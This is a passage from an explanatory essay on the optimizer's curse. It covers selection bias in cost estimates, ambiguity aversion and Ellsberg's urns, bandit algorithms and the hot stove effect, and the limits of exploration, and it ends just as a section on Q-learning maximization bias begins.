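Selection could in principle produce overruns as large as those RAND found. Suppose companies' earliest estimates were unbiased, with errors that had a standard deviation of about 45% of the true cost, and they built the 30% of plants with the lowest estimates relative to their true costs. The estimates for the plants they built would then average about 48% of the final cost, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. RAND's seven earliest estimates averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

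The same calculation is less convincing for the latest estimates, which averaged 93% of the final cost with a standard deviation of 8 points. Selection on those estimates would produce these figures if their error spread were about 12% and companies canceled more than a third of their plants after completing the engineering. Companies had usually spent a great deal by then, so such a high cancellation rate seems unlikely. However, earlier selection could have contributed if some early mistakes remained in the final estimate. For example, a company might have approved a plant partly because its engineers had overlooked a waste treatment unit. If they were still overlooking it when they made the final estimate, that estimate would also be too low.

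These calculations assume that errors follow a bell curve and that companies cared only about the estimates. They show that selection could be a large part of the explanation for early estimates, but not that it was. Nobody knows how many plants the companies considered and rejected, or how large the errors in all their estimates were.

Studies of completed plants leave out those cancelled during construction. If a company stops building a plant when its costs double, the average overrun in the study will be too low. Selection at the approval stage has the opposite effect, making overruns among completed projects larger than the error in a typical estimate.

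### What records of rejected projects could reveal

The most useful evidence would be the estimates for every project a company or government considered, including the ones it turned down. Suppose again that every project would really cost $100 million, that estimates have an error spread of $40 million, and that the board approves projects estimated at $100 million or less. The table compares unbiased estimates with estimates that omit $30 million of the cost on average.

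| | Unbiased estimates | Estimates that omit $30 million on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of approved projects | $68 million | $54 million |
| Average estimate of rejected projects | $132 million | $123 million |
| Average estimate of all projects | $100 million | $70 million |

The approved projects overrun in both cases, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart by studying only completed projects. The average for all the projects, including the rejected ones, would show the difference, but calculating it requires knowing what the rejected projects would have cost.

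Researchers can't observe the cost of a project that nobody builds, but they could ask independent engineers to make new, more careful estimates for a random sample of the candidates, without telling them which ones the board had approved. If selection is the whole explanation, the new estimates should be higher than the old ones for approved projects, lower for rejected ones and about the same on average across the sample. If the original estimates left out costs, or if their authors were optimistic or dishonest, the new estimates should be higher on average. However, the new engineers might overlook the same unknown problems in a first-of-a-kind design, and researchers would then attribute too much of the overrun to selection.

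Researchers could test whether selection causes overruns by studying projects that go ahead whatever their estimates, because the real costs of all of them eventually become known. For example, a law might require every city of a certain size to build a treatment plant. Since no plant would be chosen for its low estimate, unbiased estimates would produce no overrun on average. If these plants overran as much as similar ones that had to compete for money, selection could not be the main cause.

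Researchers need other evidence to distinguish lies from honest omissions. If promoters know the approval limit and lower their figures to get below it, unusually many estimates should fall just under the limit and unusually few just over it. Honest errors wouldn't cluster there. Researchers could also ask engineers with no stake in the project to make their own estimate from the promoter's drawings. If the engineers also arrive at a low figure, the drawings probably leave something out. If their figure is much higher, the promoter was probably optimistic or dishonest.

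Even a complete record of costs would not show how many projects were mistakes, because a reactor that costs twice its estimate may still be worth building. According to *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database*, the best-known collection of overruns lacks the data to weigh a project's benefits against its costs. To find out whether noisy estimates led a company to choose the wrong plant, researchers would also need to know what the finished plant was worth and what the best rejected alternative would have delivered.

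## Ambiguity aversion and the preference for familiar options

A decision maker with no trustworthy prior and no record of past estimates can still choose familiar options, as many people do instinctively. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for an option with known odds over one with unknown odds. Because it counts against poorly understood options, it might cancel the advantage they get from noisy estimates. It might also make people turn down unfamiliar options that are better than what they have.

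### One incumbent and ten newcomers

Suppose a company has bought parts from the same supplier for years and knows that the arrangement is worth 100. Ten other suppliers want the business. The true values of such suppliers follow a bell curve with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, and the company's estimates of them have an error spread of 20.

The newcomers' estimates have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22. On average, the highest of ten estimates is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of 90, or about 124. Only a fifth of the variance in the estimates (100 out of 500) comes from real differences between suppliers, so only a fifth of the winner's 34-point lead over the average newcomer is real, and its true value is about 97.

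At least one newcomer looks better than the incumbent 98% of the time, so a company that always takes the highest estimate will nearly always switch, and lose about 3 points on average by doing so. With only one newcomer, it would switch a third of the time and lose an average of 1.7 points per decision.

By the shrinkage formula, switching is worthwhile only if the newcomer's estimate exceeds 140, because 90 + 0.2 × (140 − 90) = 100. The best newcomer's estimate exceeds 140 about 12% of the time. A company that applies the rule correctly averages 100.2, hardly more than the 100 it would get by never considering a newcomer. At least one of the ten newcomers really is better than the incumbent 82% of the time, but the estimates are too noisy to show which one. A trial order might identify it.

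In this example, a stubborn preference for the familiar supplier is almost as good as the best possible use of the estimates. The result depends on the newcomers being worse on average. The margin by which a newcomer's estimate must beat the incumbent is

(value of the incumbent − average value of newcomers) × σ²/τ²

where σ is the error spread and τ is the standard deviation of the newcomers' true values. Here it is 10 × 400/100, or 40. The table shows the estimate at which switching begins to pay under other assumptions.

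| Error spread | Newcomers average 90 | Newcomers average 95 | Newcomers average 100 | Newcomers average 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102.5 | 101.3 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 20 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 40 | 260 | 180 | 100 | 20 |

If newcomers are as good as the incumbent on average, the company should switch whenever one looks better, however noisy the estimate. If they are better on average, the company should switch even to some that look worse, and the noisier the estimate, the worse a newcomer can look and still be worth switching to. An incumbent is usually better than the average newcomer, since the company picked it and kept it, so the left-hand columns probably describe the more common situation. But a company that inherited a mediocre supplier could be in the last column.

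Some learning algorithms penalize uncertainty by subtracting a fixed multiple of the error spread from each estimate, but no single multiple reproduces the table. When newcomers average 90, subtracting two error spreads gives the right cutoff of 140 if the spread is 20. But it gives 120 instead of 110 if the spread is 10, and 180 instead of 260 if the spread is 40.

### Ellsberg's urns

The classic evidence that people avoid unknown odds comes from a thought experiment. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each color, and the player doesn't know the mix in the other. A player who draws a ball of the color they bet on wins $100.

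Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn. But whether they are betting on red or black, they prefer the urn with the known mix. No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

In Ellsberg's other example, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, and in each pair both bets pay the same on yellow. The choices therefore break the *sure-thing principle*, the statistician Leonard Savage's rule that an event that affects two options equally should not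 influence the choice between them.

Ellsberg attributed the pattern to *ambiguity*, meaning scanty, unreliable or conflicting information about the odds. He expected it to matter outside the laboratory too, and gave the results of research and development as an example. The people he asked included trained economists and statisticians, and many, including Savage, kept their choices after he pointed out the conflict.

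Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this behavior a mathematical form in 1989. In their *maxmin* rule, a person considers a set of possible probabilities instead of one, works out an option's expected payoff under each, and judges the option by the lowest. They then choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. Applied to the single urn, the rule reproduces both of the common choices:

| Bet on | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
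|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

### No winning estimate in the urn

Maxmin players and the cautious company both stay with what they know, but the company has a reason that the players lack. The newcomer with an estimated value of 124 ranked first out of ten partly because a lucky error raised its estimate. Nobody in Ellsberg's experiment measured several urns and picked the one with the best result. Players assign the unknown urn a 50% chance because they have no reason to favor either color, so selection has not raised that figure.

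Players can remove uncertainty about their chances by flipping a coin to decide which color to bet on. If the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black ones, the chance of winning is half of 80% plus half of 20%, which is 50%, and the same holds for any other mix. For a player who cares about average winnings, the unknown urn is then worth $50, the same as the known one. Ellsberg mentions that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had run versions in which students could choose their color by coin flip.

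Selection would matter if there were many unknown urns. Suppose there are ten, each equally likely to hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A player draws four balls from each, then bets on red in the urn that gave the most red balls. About 89% of the time, at least one urn gives four red balls out of four. The estimate from the sample is that every ball in that urn is red, but the chance that the next ball is red averages only 83%. Although the estimate is inflated, the player should still prefer this urn to the one with 50 balls of each color. A maxmin player whose set of probabilities covers every possible mix would turn it down, because the four red balls could have been the only red ones in the urn.

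Noise is therefore a reason to prefer the familiar option only when the shrunken estimate falls below what that option is worth.

### Bets offered by someone who knows more

Unknown odds also deserve caution when another person knows them. In *Ambiguity and rationality*, Frisch and Baron (1988) define ambiguity as the feeling that information relevant to a prediction is missing, and argue that people can have several rational reasons to respond to it. According to Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, Frisch and Baron's reasons include that other people, such as an opponent, may know or control the missing information, and that it may become available later, so waiting is worthwhile.

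A small change to Ellsberg's game shows how much an informed opponent matters. Suppose again that every mix of red and black is equally likely, but the person offering the bet has looked inside the urn and always makes the rarer color the winning one. The player's chance of winning then averages about 25%, and flipping a coin doesn't help because the player no longer chooses the color.

Suppliers, charities and promoters of new projects are often in that opponent's position. They know more than the buyer about their own weaknesses, and they choose which trial results, reference customers and forecasts to present. A buyer who hears only from suppliers with something impressive to show is seeing a selected group, even if the group is a single supplier.

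Frisch and Baron still accept the standard theory of maximizing expected utility. In their view, it prescribes the best decision given what a person knows, including the fact that some information is missing.

### The dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Some economists treated Ellsberg's choices as a matter of taste, no less rational than a dislike of risk. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject this view in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), whose final version was published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*.

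Much of their case concerns how a person who makes Ellsberg's choices handles a series of decisions. Suppose a player can buy an add-on that pays $100 if the ball from the single urn is yellow. Someone then draws the ball and announces only that it isn't yellow, and the player bets on red or black. A player without the add-on planned to bet on red, while a player with it planned to bet on black, because black and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. The add-on is worthless by the time they bet, yet if both players stick to their plans, they will bet differently because one of them bought it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting money already spent affect a decision.

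Players who reconsider after the announcement rules out yellow will favor red under the maxmin rule, because the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. A player with the add-on who foresees this change of mind expects the news to reduce their lowest expected payoff from $67 to $33, so they would pay to avoid hearing it, even though it is true, relevant and free.

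Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such a player avoids the announcement only because they have no way to commit themselves to betting on black, not because they dislike information. He argues that anyone who wants to allow for every kind of ambiguity aversion must give up one of two attractive principles: judging each decision only by what can still happen, or always carrying out the original plan. He thinks people can choose which to give up, provided they are still comfortable with their choices after thinking them over.

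Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem that doesn't treat those choices as rational. People learn to be wary from buying used cars and betting against others who may know more or be able to change the odds. Ambiguity aversion would then be a sensible habit that people misapply to an urn nobody has rigged.

They support this with an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, in which about 80% of participants avoided the unknown urn. Halevy also tested whether participants could work out the overall odds of a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Of those who could, 96% were indifferent between known and unknown odds, and of those who couldn't, 95% avoided unknown odds. But in another experiment, described in RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making*, more than two thirds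 of participants who understood a harder version of the problem well still avoided the ambiguous option, so a failure to do the arithmetic can't explain their choices.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend caution on different grounds. They imagine an official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. Acting on a made-up probability would satisfy Savage's axioms, but the official could hardly defend the decision to bereaved parents. Gilboa and colleagues describe two common responses, following the default unless there is good reason to depart from it and planning for the worst case. They concede that neither is perfectly rational, but think that some situations have no perfectly rational choice.

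Chris Smith raised a similar objection to invented priors for speculative charities, and it applies to the supplier example if the company can't say how good newcomers usually are. Suppose it knows only that their average is between 80 and 100. A newcomer with an estimate of 124 is then worth between 89 and 105. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls switching "objectively rational" only if it is better under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is better. Neither condition holds here, and under the maxmin rule the company would keep the incumbent until a newcomer's estimate passed 180.

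Whether this caution helps depends on how good newcomers are on average. If they really average 80, always taking the highest estimate loses about 11 points per decision, but if they average 100, staying with the incumbent loses about 7.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that nobody has shown that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity, but he thinks ambiguity calls for something other than a made-up prior. His example is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. If a god exists, following the right faith is worth 9, a wrong faith −11 and a secular life −10. If no god exists, a religious life is worth −1 and a secular one 0. With only one possible god, religion is the better bet if that god has more than a 5% chance of existing, and someone with no firm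 evidence might easily allow 5%.

The argument fails when there are many equally plausible faiths. If one of the gods exists, choosing one of m faiths at random has an expected value of −11 + 20/m. If m is more than 20, this is below −10, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists. Someone who still picks a faith is acting as though it had at least a 5% chance and the others less, although the evidence is the same for all of them.

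A donor choosing among dozens of speculative causes, each with a vague chance of an enormous benefit, could make the same mistake. If only a hunch distinguishes the causes, it determines the choice. Nehring's argument is weaker when evidence can detect differences between the causes, or when the money can help several at once.

### Corrections that go wrong

The best correction for noise need not look like caution. In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) study errors in how people process information about gambles. If a person's perceptions are unbiased, the optimizer's curse makes them overvalue whichever gamble they choose. Steiner and Stewart find that the perceptions that lead to the best choices exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones.

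Shrinkage can have a similar effect. If chances of winning average 40% and a person gives their own reading a weight of 0.9, they will treat a reading of 2% as about 6% and a reading of 95% as about 90%. A long shot then looks better than it did, whereas a general dislike of uncertainty would make it look worse. An earlier version, *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (2014), also derives a bias toward the status quo as a correction for the same curse. That bias is closer to the company's preference for its old supplier.

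People who correct their estimates by learning from experience can become too cautious. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) describes an entrepreneur who compares the forecasts for her past projects with the results, finds that the forecasts were too high on average, and subtracts the difference from the next forecast. This can make her too cautious because her records cover only the projects she approved.

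The 2022 version of *Naive Calibration* follows the process step by step. Suppose each project costs $400,000 and is equally likely to bring in any amount from zero to $1 million. Half the forecasts are exactly right, and the other half are random numbers from the same range. Across all projects, the forecasts are unbiased.

1. The entrepreneur starts by approving every project with a forecast above $400,000. The forecasts for these average $700,000, but the projects bring in only $600,000.
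2. She concludes that forecasts are $100,000 too high and raises her cutoff to $500,000.
3. Projects above the new cutoff have forecasts averaging $750,000 and bring in $625,000. The gap has grown to $125,000, so she raises the cutoff to $525,000.
4. The gap grows again, by less each time, and the cutoff settles at about $533,000.

The best cutoff is $300,000, which is below the cost. The average project brings in $500,000, so a low forecast that is wrong half the time should not deter the entrepreneur. Her mistake is to apply the average error of all her approved projects to the ones near the cutoff, where the forecasts are much less inflated.

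The mistake grows with the noise. The next table gives the result for different shares of correct forecasts, along with the average profit for each project she considers.

| Forecasts that are exactly right | Cutoff she learns | Best cutoff | Profit with learned cutoff | Profit with best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $421,000 | $389,000 | $168,000 | $168,000 |
| 50% | $533,000 | $300,000 | $109,000 | $123,000 |
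| 20% | $667,000 | $0 | $56,000 | $100,000 |

A company that kept separate records for familiar and unfamiliar projects would thus learn to demand far more of the unfamiliar ones, and would look ambiguity averse to an outsider. In the bottom row, it should approve every project but turns down two thirds of them. Taking the forecasts at face value would earn $84,000 per project, which is more than the company earns with the correction.

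The example favors boldness because the average project is worth more than it costs. If each project cost $600,000 and half the forecasts were right, the best cutoff would be $700,000. The entrepreneur would then be right to be cautious, but would still overdo it by setting a cutoff of $800,000.

Antler and Bachi suggest that this process may help explain why companies demand returns on new investments well above their cost of capital. They also apply it to auctions in which a bidder learns an object's value only by winning it. When there are more rivals, the winner's estimate tends to be more inflated, and bidders become more pessimistic. Some transport agencies adjust their forecasts using the record of completed projects, and Antler and Bachi warn that this method has the same flaw if past forecasts influenced which projects went ahead. Part of the adjustment is justified if the forecasts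 left out real costs, as many forecasts for first-of-a-kind plants probably did.

### How people's caution compares

Ambiguity aversion occurs even without selection among noisy estimates, so it is not a response to that selection. The simplest urn choice involves two options and no measurements, and most people still avoid the unknown odds.

Klein and colleagues found the same in a choice where the averages were explicit. They asked 47 students to choose between a 70% chance of winning $100 and a quiz with the same prize. A computer would pick one of two sets of questions at random, and students at their university had a 50% chance of answering one set perfectly and a 90% chance of answering the other perfectly. The quiz therefore also gave a 70% chance on average, yet 70% of the students chose the known odds. The study had no control group, and some students may have doubted their own knowledge.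 But other studies the paper cites found that people will pay extra to draw from an urn whose contents they know, and will choose it even when an urn with unknown contents offers better odds on average.

Evidence reduces ambiguity aversion less than it should. Ellsberg reports that people who drew two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, became only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. They would still pay much less for a bet on that urn than for one on the known urn.

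People's attitudes toward losses also don't match the caution that selection warrants. Choosing the lowest cost estimate favors underestimates just as choosing the highest profit estimate favors overestimates, so people have as much reason to be cautious about losses as about gains. Experiments generally find ambiguity aversion when people stand to win money, but in some of them most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose it.

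Other findings fit shrinkage better. Ambiguity aversion is stronger when the chance of winning is moderate or high than when it is low. Shrinkage would produce roughly this pattern because it lowers high estimates and raises low ones, although it doesn't explain the aversion when the chance is even. People are also less averse to ambiguity when they feel they know the subject, which would make sense if their knowledge made their estimates more accurate.

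But people can feel knowledgeable without being accurate. In a study by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky that Klein and colleagues describe, people predicted the results of American football games, then chose between betting on their own prediction and entering a lottery they thought had the same chance of winning. When they thought that chance was at least 50%, those who felt they knew football well preferred to bet on their prediction. Some caution would have been justified, because a person's most confident predictions are the most likely to be inflated.

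People also avoid the unknown urn more when others will see what was in it, which suggests that they are partly guarding against blame. An employee is more likely to have to explain hiring a bad new supplier than keeping a mediocre one. Avoiding blame may be reasonable for the employee, but it has little to do with how noisy the estimates are.

People can also be too bold when selection is at work. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, thinks typical investors are too cautious when nobody knows the odds and not cautious enough when the other side knows more than they do. The business students who overpaid for jars of coins were also not cautious enough.

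## When trying the least understood option is the right choice

The company in the supplier example chose once and kept the result, but many choices repeat. The commuter picks a route every morning, and if a promising shortcut proves slow, she loses a few minutes and takes her old route the next day. Trying the shortcut corrects her overestimate, but if she underestimates a good route, the error can last for years because she never drives it. Favoring poorly understood options can therefore be the right policy when choices repeat, results are visible and mistakes do little harm.

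### Slot machines and the upper confidence bound

The standard model of repeated choice is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several machines that pay out at random. The player doesn't know the machines' average payouts and sees only the payouts of the machines they play. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) measures a strategy by its total regret, the expected loss from not playing the best machine every time.

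A player who always chooses the machine with the highest average so far can get stuck on a worse one permanently. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give a classic example with two machines that pay either 0 or 1. The player tries each once. If the better machine pays 0 and the worse one pays 1, the player never returns to the better machine, because the worse one's average can never fall to 0. If the machines pay 1 with probabilities of 60% and 50%, this happens 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5).

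The *upper confidence bound* rule avoids the trap by giving each machine credit for being poorly understood. As Cesa-Bianchi sets it out in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the player tries every machine once and from then on picks the one with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all plays so far and n counts the plays of that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a machine collects plays and grows slowly while the player neglects it.

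Suppose that after 100 plays one machine has averaged 0.6 over 90 plays and another has averaged 0.4 over 10. Their bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the second machine scores 1.36 against 0.92 and gets the next play. If its average stays at 0.4, its score falls below the first machine's after 25 more plays, and the player switches back. A machine that looks good only because of a few lucky payouts loses its lead in the same way, since more plays tend to bring its average closer to its true value and reduce its bonus.

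Auer and colleagues' proof makes this precise for payouts between 0 and 1. After the first round of tries, the player picks an inferior machine only if at least one of three things is true:

- The best machine has been so unlucky that even with its bonus it scores below its true average.
- The inferior machine has been so lucky that its average exceeds the truth by more than its bonus.
- The inferior machine has had so few plays that its bonus is still more than half the gap between the two true averages.

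The bonus is large enough to make the first two conditions very rare. The third stops being true after about 8 ln t / gap² plays of the inferior machine. If the machines' averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the rule's expected regret over 100,000 plays is at most about 920. A player who always follows the highest average loses at least 2,000 on average, because one time in five they lose 0.1 on nearly every play. Over a million plays, these figures become about 1,100 and 20,000. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no strategy can avoid some logarithmic growth in regret.

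Other ways of exploring can work as well or better. Auer and colleagues tested a strategy that usually plays the machine that looks best but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time. It almost always did best when well tuned, but its results worsened quickly when it was badly tuned. A refined version of the upper confidence bound rule usually came close to the well-tuned strategy without such tuning.

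### The hot stove effect

A learner who explores too little becomes too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People repeat what has worked, so they keep testing the options they overrate and correct those estimates, but they stop testing the options they underrate and leave those errors in place.

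Suppose the commuter knows her old route well and drives a new one as long as its average saving stays above zero. Her daily savings again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. If the new route really saves 3 minutes a day, she still drops it for good 47% of the time, usually after the first morning. If it is exactly as good as the old one, she is certain to drop it eventually, because bad luck will at some point push its average below zero.

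Noise therefore helps a poorly understood option come first in a single choice from a long list. But when someone chooses repeatedly and follows the averages, noise makes the option more likely to look bad at some point, and they then stop choosing it. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against both risky and new options, and that an organization can look risk averse or resistant to change simply because it learns this way.

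The bias can arise even when no one abandons an option completely. In an example from Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, an option has a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero 59% of the time. An early average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more samples, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

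A learner who applies shrinkage with the right prior avoids the bias on average. But Denrell proves that when values and errors follow bell curves, most such learners still end up with an estimate below the prior's average. The bias disappears on average because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

Laboratory experiments support the hot stove effect, according to Denrell, and finance researchers have used it to explain how much risk executives take. It may also explain why people underrate the trustworthiness of others, since someone who distrusts strangers rarely gives them a chance to show they are reliable.

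Language models can get stuck in a similar way. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model repeatedly give arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The model could see each assistant's record. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, tended to settle on one assistant within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. The upper confidence bound rule mostly chose the better assistant. In more complex tasks, telling the models to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked worse than choosing at random.

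Training can increase total reward while making this problem worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandit games had lower regret than before training but abandoned the best option early more often.

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly, or remember less reliably, are less prone to the hot stove effect and try more risky and new options. But they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

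### What a trial order is worth

In the supplier example, the best-looking of ten newcomers typically has an estimate of 124. The incumbent is worth 100, and switching blind to the newcomer loses about 3 points per period. Now suppose that the company can find out the newcomer's true value before it decides. It will switch only if that value is above 100, so it can gain but not lose from the decision. The gain takes four steps to work out:

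1. Shrinkage turns the estimate of 124 into an expected true value of 90 + 0.2 × 34, or 96.8.
2. The true value could still differ from 96.8. The variance that remains is σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), which is 400 × 100 / 500 = 80, so the standard deviation is about 8.9.
3. The newcomer has to be 3.2 points better than expected to match the incumbent. That is 0.36 standard deviations, and a bell curve gives a 36% chance of exceeding it.
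4. When the newcomer is better than the incumbent, it is better by an average of 6.1 points. The option to switch is therefore worth 0.36 × 6.1, or about 2.2 points per period.

If the company has to buy from the newcomer for a whole period to learn its true value, it gives up an expected 3.2 points on the trial and recovers them after two later periods. If it can learn as much from a trial order for a tenth of the parts, it gives up about 0.3 points and recovers them after one.

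Real trials are imprecise. The next table shows how the gain falls as the trial's own error spread rises, assuming the company combines the trial's result with what it already knows.

| Error spread of the trial | Gain per later period | Later periods needed to repay a full-period trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 9 |

The gain from a trial comes from the remaining uncertainty about the newcomer's true value. If the company expected the newcomer to be worth 96.8 with a standard deviation of only 2, even a perfect trial would be worth just 0.05 per period. A noisy estimate alone doesn't justify a trial. If newcomers' true values varied by only 2 points around 90, almost none would beat the incumbent, so a trial would rarely help.

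Trying more newcomers finds better ones but loses more points during the trials. If the company learned the true values of all ten, it would gain about 5.9 points per period. But the average newcomer is 10 points worse than the incumbent, so ten full-period trials would lose about 100 points, which would take 18 later periods to recover.

### Measuring every proposal better

A company can also improve all its estimates before it ranks anything. Liu and Chamberlain (2019), in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, calculate what this is worth to a firm that funds the highest-ranked proposals on a list. If true values and errors follow bell curves and the average proposal is worth nothing, reducing the error spread from σ₁ to σ₂ multiplies the average true value of the chosen proposals by

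√(τ² + σ₁²) / √(τ² + σ₂²)

For the simulated charities, where τ is 100, reducing the error spread from 200 to 50 gives a factor of 2, close to the increase from 85 to 181 lives that titotal found.

Liu and Chamberlain apply their model to 6,700 experiments on shopping websites. They estimate that the true effects of the changes on the purchase rate have a standard deviation of about 0.6%. Given that figure, reducing the spread of measurement errors from 1% to 0.4% would make the chosen changes 62% more valuable on average. This percentage is the same however many changes a firm carries out, but the absolute gain per change is smaller for firms that carry out many, because they soon run out of outstanding ones. Firms that carry out only a few can't count on the average gain, because luck affects their results more. Liu and Chamberlain therefore think better measurement may be justified only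 for larger organizations, at least as a way to improve rankings.

### When exploring fails

The case for trying a poorly understood option depends on the chooser seeing the result, being able to go back, not risking too large a loss in one trial, and having enough later choices to use what they learn.

Without feedback, an overrated option stays overrated. If the company couldn't tell good parts from bad, it would keep losing about 3 points per period with the newcomer. Under the upper confidence bound rule, the count of plays would rise and the bonus would shrink, but the average would never move toward the true value. Many speculative charities also lack this feedback. A donor who pays for work to prevent human extinction will see that humanity survived, but they would most likely have seen that anyway.

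Reversibility matters because the company needs evidence before it commits. If it must scrap its old supplier's tooling to test a new supplier, it has to commit before it learns anything. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, proves that waiting doesn't always help. In one of his examples, a device may be healthy or worn. Running it harder earns more and reveals more about its condition, but if the device is worn, this also uses up its limited tolerance for heat. An operator who stays within the limits of a worn device can collect only a fixed amount of evidence, no matter how long the job lasts. The evidence they need before exceeding those limits grows with the length of the job, because Saligrama requires a lower risk of failure on longer jobs. On a long enough job, the operator of a healthy device will therefore usually keep running it too gently, and the lost earnings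 grow in proportion to the job's length.

The problem disappears when a safe action can be repeated and keeps providing information. Saligrama's example is a braking system in which braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative.

A project that can't be undone, such as building a reactor, may still serve as a trial for later ones. China built its second series of AP1000s much faster than its first. The extra cost of a first reactor can be worth paying if the builder goes on to build many more and applies the lessons, but not if it builds only one.

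The third condition limits the loss from a single trial. Suppose a newcomer's first delivery has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes the company lose 1,000 points. The expected loss from a full-period trial rises from 3.2 to 13.2 points, and recovering it takes about six later periods instead of two. If the defect would make the company lose 10,000 points, recovery takes about 47 periods.

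Auer and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming payouts between 0 and 1. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can act or do nothing in each round. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as the situation becomes less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, which no number of later rounds can make up for. Liaw and Plaut's method acts and learns only in situations close enough to familiar ones. Even this method fails if every situation is very unfamiliar, because then no safe way to learn exists.

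Small risks also add up when trials repeat. With a 0.1% chance of disaster in each trial, the chance of getting through 1,000 trials without one is 37%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning methods with guarantees try every possible behavior and assume that no mistake is permanent. They replace some of the trials with questions to a mentor. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner becomes almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. They prove that without that assumption, in the worst case, a learner must keep asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

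The last condition is that whoever makes the early choices also benefits from the later ones. A company with one period left on its contracts should not pay for a full-period trial that takes two periods to repay. For the same reason, a crowd of short-term users explores too little. Banihashem and colleagues model people who arrive one after another, see all earlier results and make a few choices each. Each person explores only as far as it helps their own choices. For any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive probability that the group gives up on the better of two options after a limited number of tries.

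More initial data makes failure less likely, but only slowly. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves a minimum chance of failure when each person makes one choice. If the options are close in value, this minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of initial samples, so a hundred times as much data reduces it only tenfold. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that someone other than the people choosing has to encourage exploration. For example, a shopping site could offer a discount on a product with two bad reviews.

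## Maximization bias in Q-learning and the double estimator

Many real decisions affect which options are available next, unlike a gambler's choice of slot machine. A commuter who takes the highway, for example, can no longer turn onto the back roads. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences of decisions. A program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward over time.

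The value of an early action depends on the choices that follow it. Many agents estimate the value of those later choices by taking the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse also affects their estimate of the early action. In a one-time choice, an unbiased noisy estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but in reinforcement learning, the estimate for an action that leads to noisy choices is too high on average.

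### The Q-learning update

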